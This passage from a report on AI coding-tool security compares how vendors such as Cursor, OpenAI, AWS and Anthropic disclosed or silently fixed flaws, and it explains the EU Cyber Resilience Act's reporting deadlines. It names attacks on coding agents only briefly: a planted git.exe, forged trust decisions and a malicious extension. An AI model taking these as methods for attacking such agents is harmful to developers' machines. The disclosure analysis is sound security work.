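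VulnCheck reserved a number for the git.exe flaw on 15 July and published the record two days later. The published number gave customers a common way to refer to the flaw and gave security products something to search for, weeks before Cursor confirmed a fix.

But an outside body usually can't say which versions are affected, because that requires the vendor's help or a lot of testing. VulnCheck's record, last updated on 28 July, names only version 3.2.16, the last one that Mindgard had tested, and gives no fixed version. Two of its fields also conflict. One treats all unlisted versions as affected, so a scanner using it would keep flagging 3.13.25. The other identifies the vulnerable product as exactly 3.2.16, so a scanner using it would pass the older version in which Mindgard first found the flaw.

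At least one company, Action1, which sells software for managing updates, wrongly wrote that version 3.2.16 "addresses" the vulnerability. An administrator who relied on this would have installed the vulnerable version, believing it was the fix.

### Silent fixes and automatic updates

A silent fix is a repair that the vendor ships without an advisory, a CVE record or a changelog entry. Cursor's three-day repair of its worktree step is an example. Cursor published no advisory and left the build out of its July changelog, according to Infosecurity Magazine, though it had published advisories for this pattern of flaw twice before.

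Other vendors' records vary a good deal, even within one company.

| Flaw | Repair | What the vendor published |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's task file | 0.11 | A security bulletin, a CVE record and revised documentation |
| Git settings in Codex | Command-line version 0.131.0, and new desktop versions | Three CVE records |
| Claude Code's forged trust decision | 2.1.84 | An advisory and a CVE record |
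| Claude Code's start-up Git call, second time | 2.1.196 | Nothing in the changelog about Git or the trust prompt |
| Cursor's git.exe | 3.13.25 recommended | A forum statement, updated in August |
| Cursor's worktree step | Build of 23 July 2026 | No advisory or changelog entry |
| Copilot CLI's git.exe | None promised by June 2026 | Nothing, since GitHub doesn't disclose reports it rates as low severity |

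AWS and OpenAI did much better than Cursor, because an administrator can look up their flaws and see which version to install. But AWS published its bulletin only after the researchers had published, and paddo found that none of OpenAI's three records appears among the advisories in Codex's repository, so a developer who watched only that page would have missed them.

OpenAI also seems to have waited to warn users. The repaired desktop versions have numbers beginning with 26.519. If that stands for 19 May 2026, users who hadn't updated went about 105 days without a public warning. OpenAI may have had a good reason to wait, since attackers could have used the details of the flaw against those users and against other agents with the same weakness.

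The best argument for a silent fix is that most coding tools update themselves. If nearly everyone has the repair within days, an advisory gives them nothing to do and tells attackers what to try on the rest. This is a reasonable case for a short delay. It is a poor case for never telling anyone, for several reasons:

- Some companies control updates themselves and install only what they have approved. An advisory tells them which update is urgent.
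- An update doesn't show whether someone used the flaw earlier. A security team can search its old process records only if it knows what to look for and which versions were vulnerable.
- Makers of similar tools can learn from an advisory. The worktree step, the cloud review and the planted git.exe were all variations on flaws that somebody had already described.
- The finder may publish anyway. Manifold described the worktree flaw 18 days after the repair, so Cursor's silence hid little from attackers for long.

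A vendor can fix a flaw through automatic updates and still publish an advisory, as Anthropic did for the forged trust decision. According to Corgea's *Claude Code*, Anthropic noted in the advisory that users on standard automatic updates had already received the fix.

An editor that updates its extensions automatically can install a malicious version as easily as a repaired one. On 29 October 2026, Cursor found a malicious version of the Claude Code extension, made by someone other than Anthropic, in the marketplace from which Cursor users install extensions.

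Cursor handled that incident far more openly than the git.exe flaw. It published its *Security notice* on the day of the discovery, with instructions for checking and cleaning a machine. It estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected and promised to contact them directly. Cursor may have improved its communication, as it promised in August. It may also take an actual attack more seriously than a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.

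### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required vendors that sell software or hardware in the European Union to report some flaws to the authorities. Most of the Act's other requirements will apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

Vendors must report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if solid evidence shows that an attacker has used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to this, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024). The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines.

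| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Within a month |

Suppose a vendor learns at 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 that attackers have used a planted program against its users. It has to send the early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and the full notification by 9:00 on Thursday. If it releases a fix on 18 December, the final report is due within 14 days, by 1 January. If it never offers a remedy, the 14-day period never begins, although the authorities can ask for interim reports.

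The vendor sends each report once, through a single online platform, to both a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, described the platform as live in mid-September.

The duty to report applies even to makers of free AI coding tools, because Springlex's annotated text defines a manufacturer as someone who markets a product under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations that look after open-source software must report too, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. The law firm Freshfields points out that the duty also covers products that were on the market before December 2027.

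An unexploited zero-day doesn't trigger the duty. Mindgard ran its git.exe demonstration on its own test machine, and nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. Even if the duty had applied since December 2025, Cursor could have left Mindgard's report unanswered for 211 days without breaching the duty. According to the guide cyberresilienceact.eu, a vendor that finds and patches a flaw before anyone exploits it should handle it through its normal process. Anyone may voluntarily report vulnerabilities that the duty doesn't cover, so a finder whose vendor isn't responding can still take the flaw to a national team.

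New evidence could change whether a vendor has to report an attack. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that the duty depends on when the vendor learns of the attack, and that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting period. If a company searched its old process records today and found that Cursor had started a stranger's git.exe in March, Cursor would probably have 24 hours to report the attack after hearing about it. But attacks through private archives leave little evidence, so vendors may seldom learn of the ones they would have to report.

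October's malicious extension is more likely to need reporting. An incident that can lead to malicious code running on users' machines may count as severe, though it isn't obvious that an extension marketplace is part of the editor for this purpose. If it is, Cursor's early warning was due on 30 October.

Two later texts add to the reporting rules but don't change these deadlines. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 confirms that vendors must report exploited flaws even in products they no longer support, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881 lets the authorities delay passing a report on to other countries' teams. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* attributes this to concern that a register of exploited and often unfixed flaws would be an extraordinary target for attackers.

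Article 14 also requires vendors to tell affected users about an exploited flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. From December 2027, the Act's first annex will require vendors to publish information about a vulnerability once they have released a security update for it, even if nobody has exploited it. This information must include the vulnerability's severity and how users can identify affected products. Vendors may delay publication in justified cases to give users time to install the update.

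That should make silent fixes much harder to defend in the EU. A vendor could still argue that the behaviour it changed was never a vulnerability, as Cursor in effect did with the worktree step. But the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for flaws outside a bounty programme's scope.
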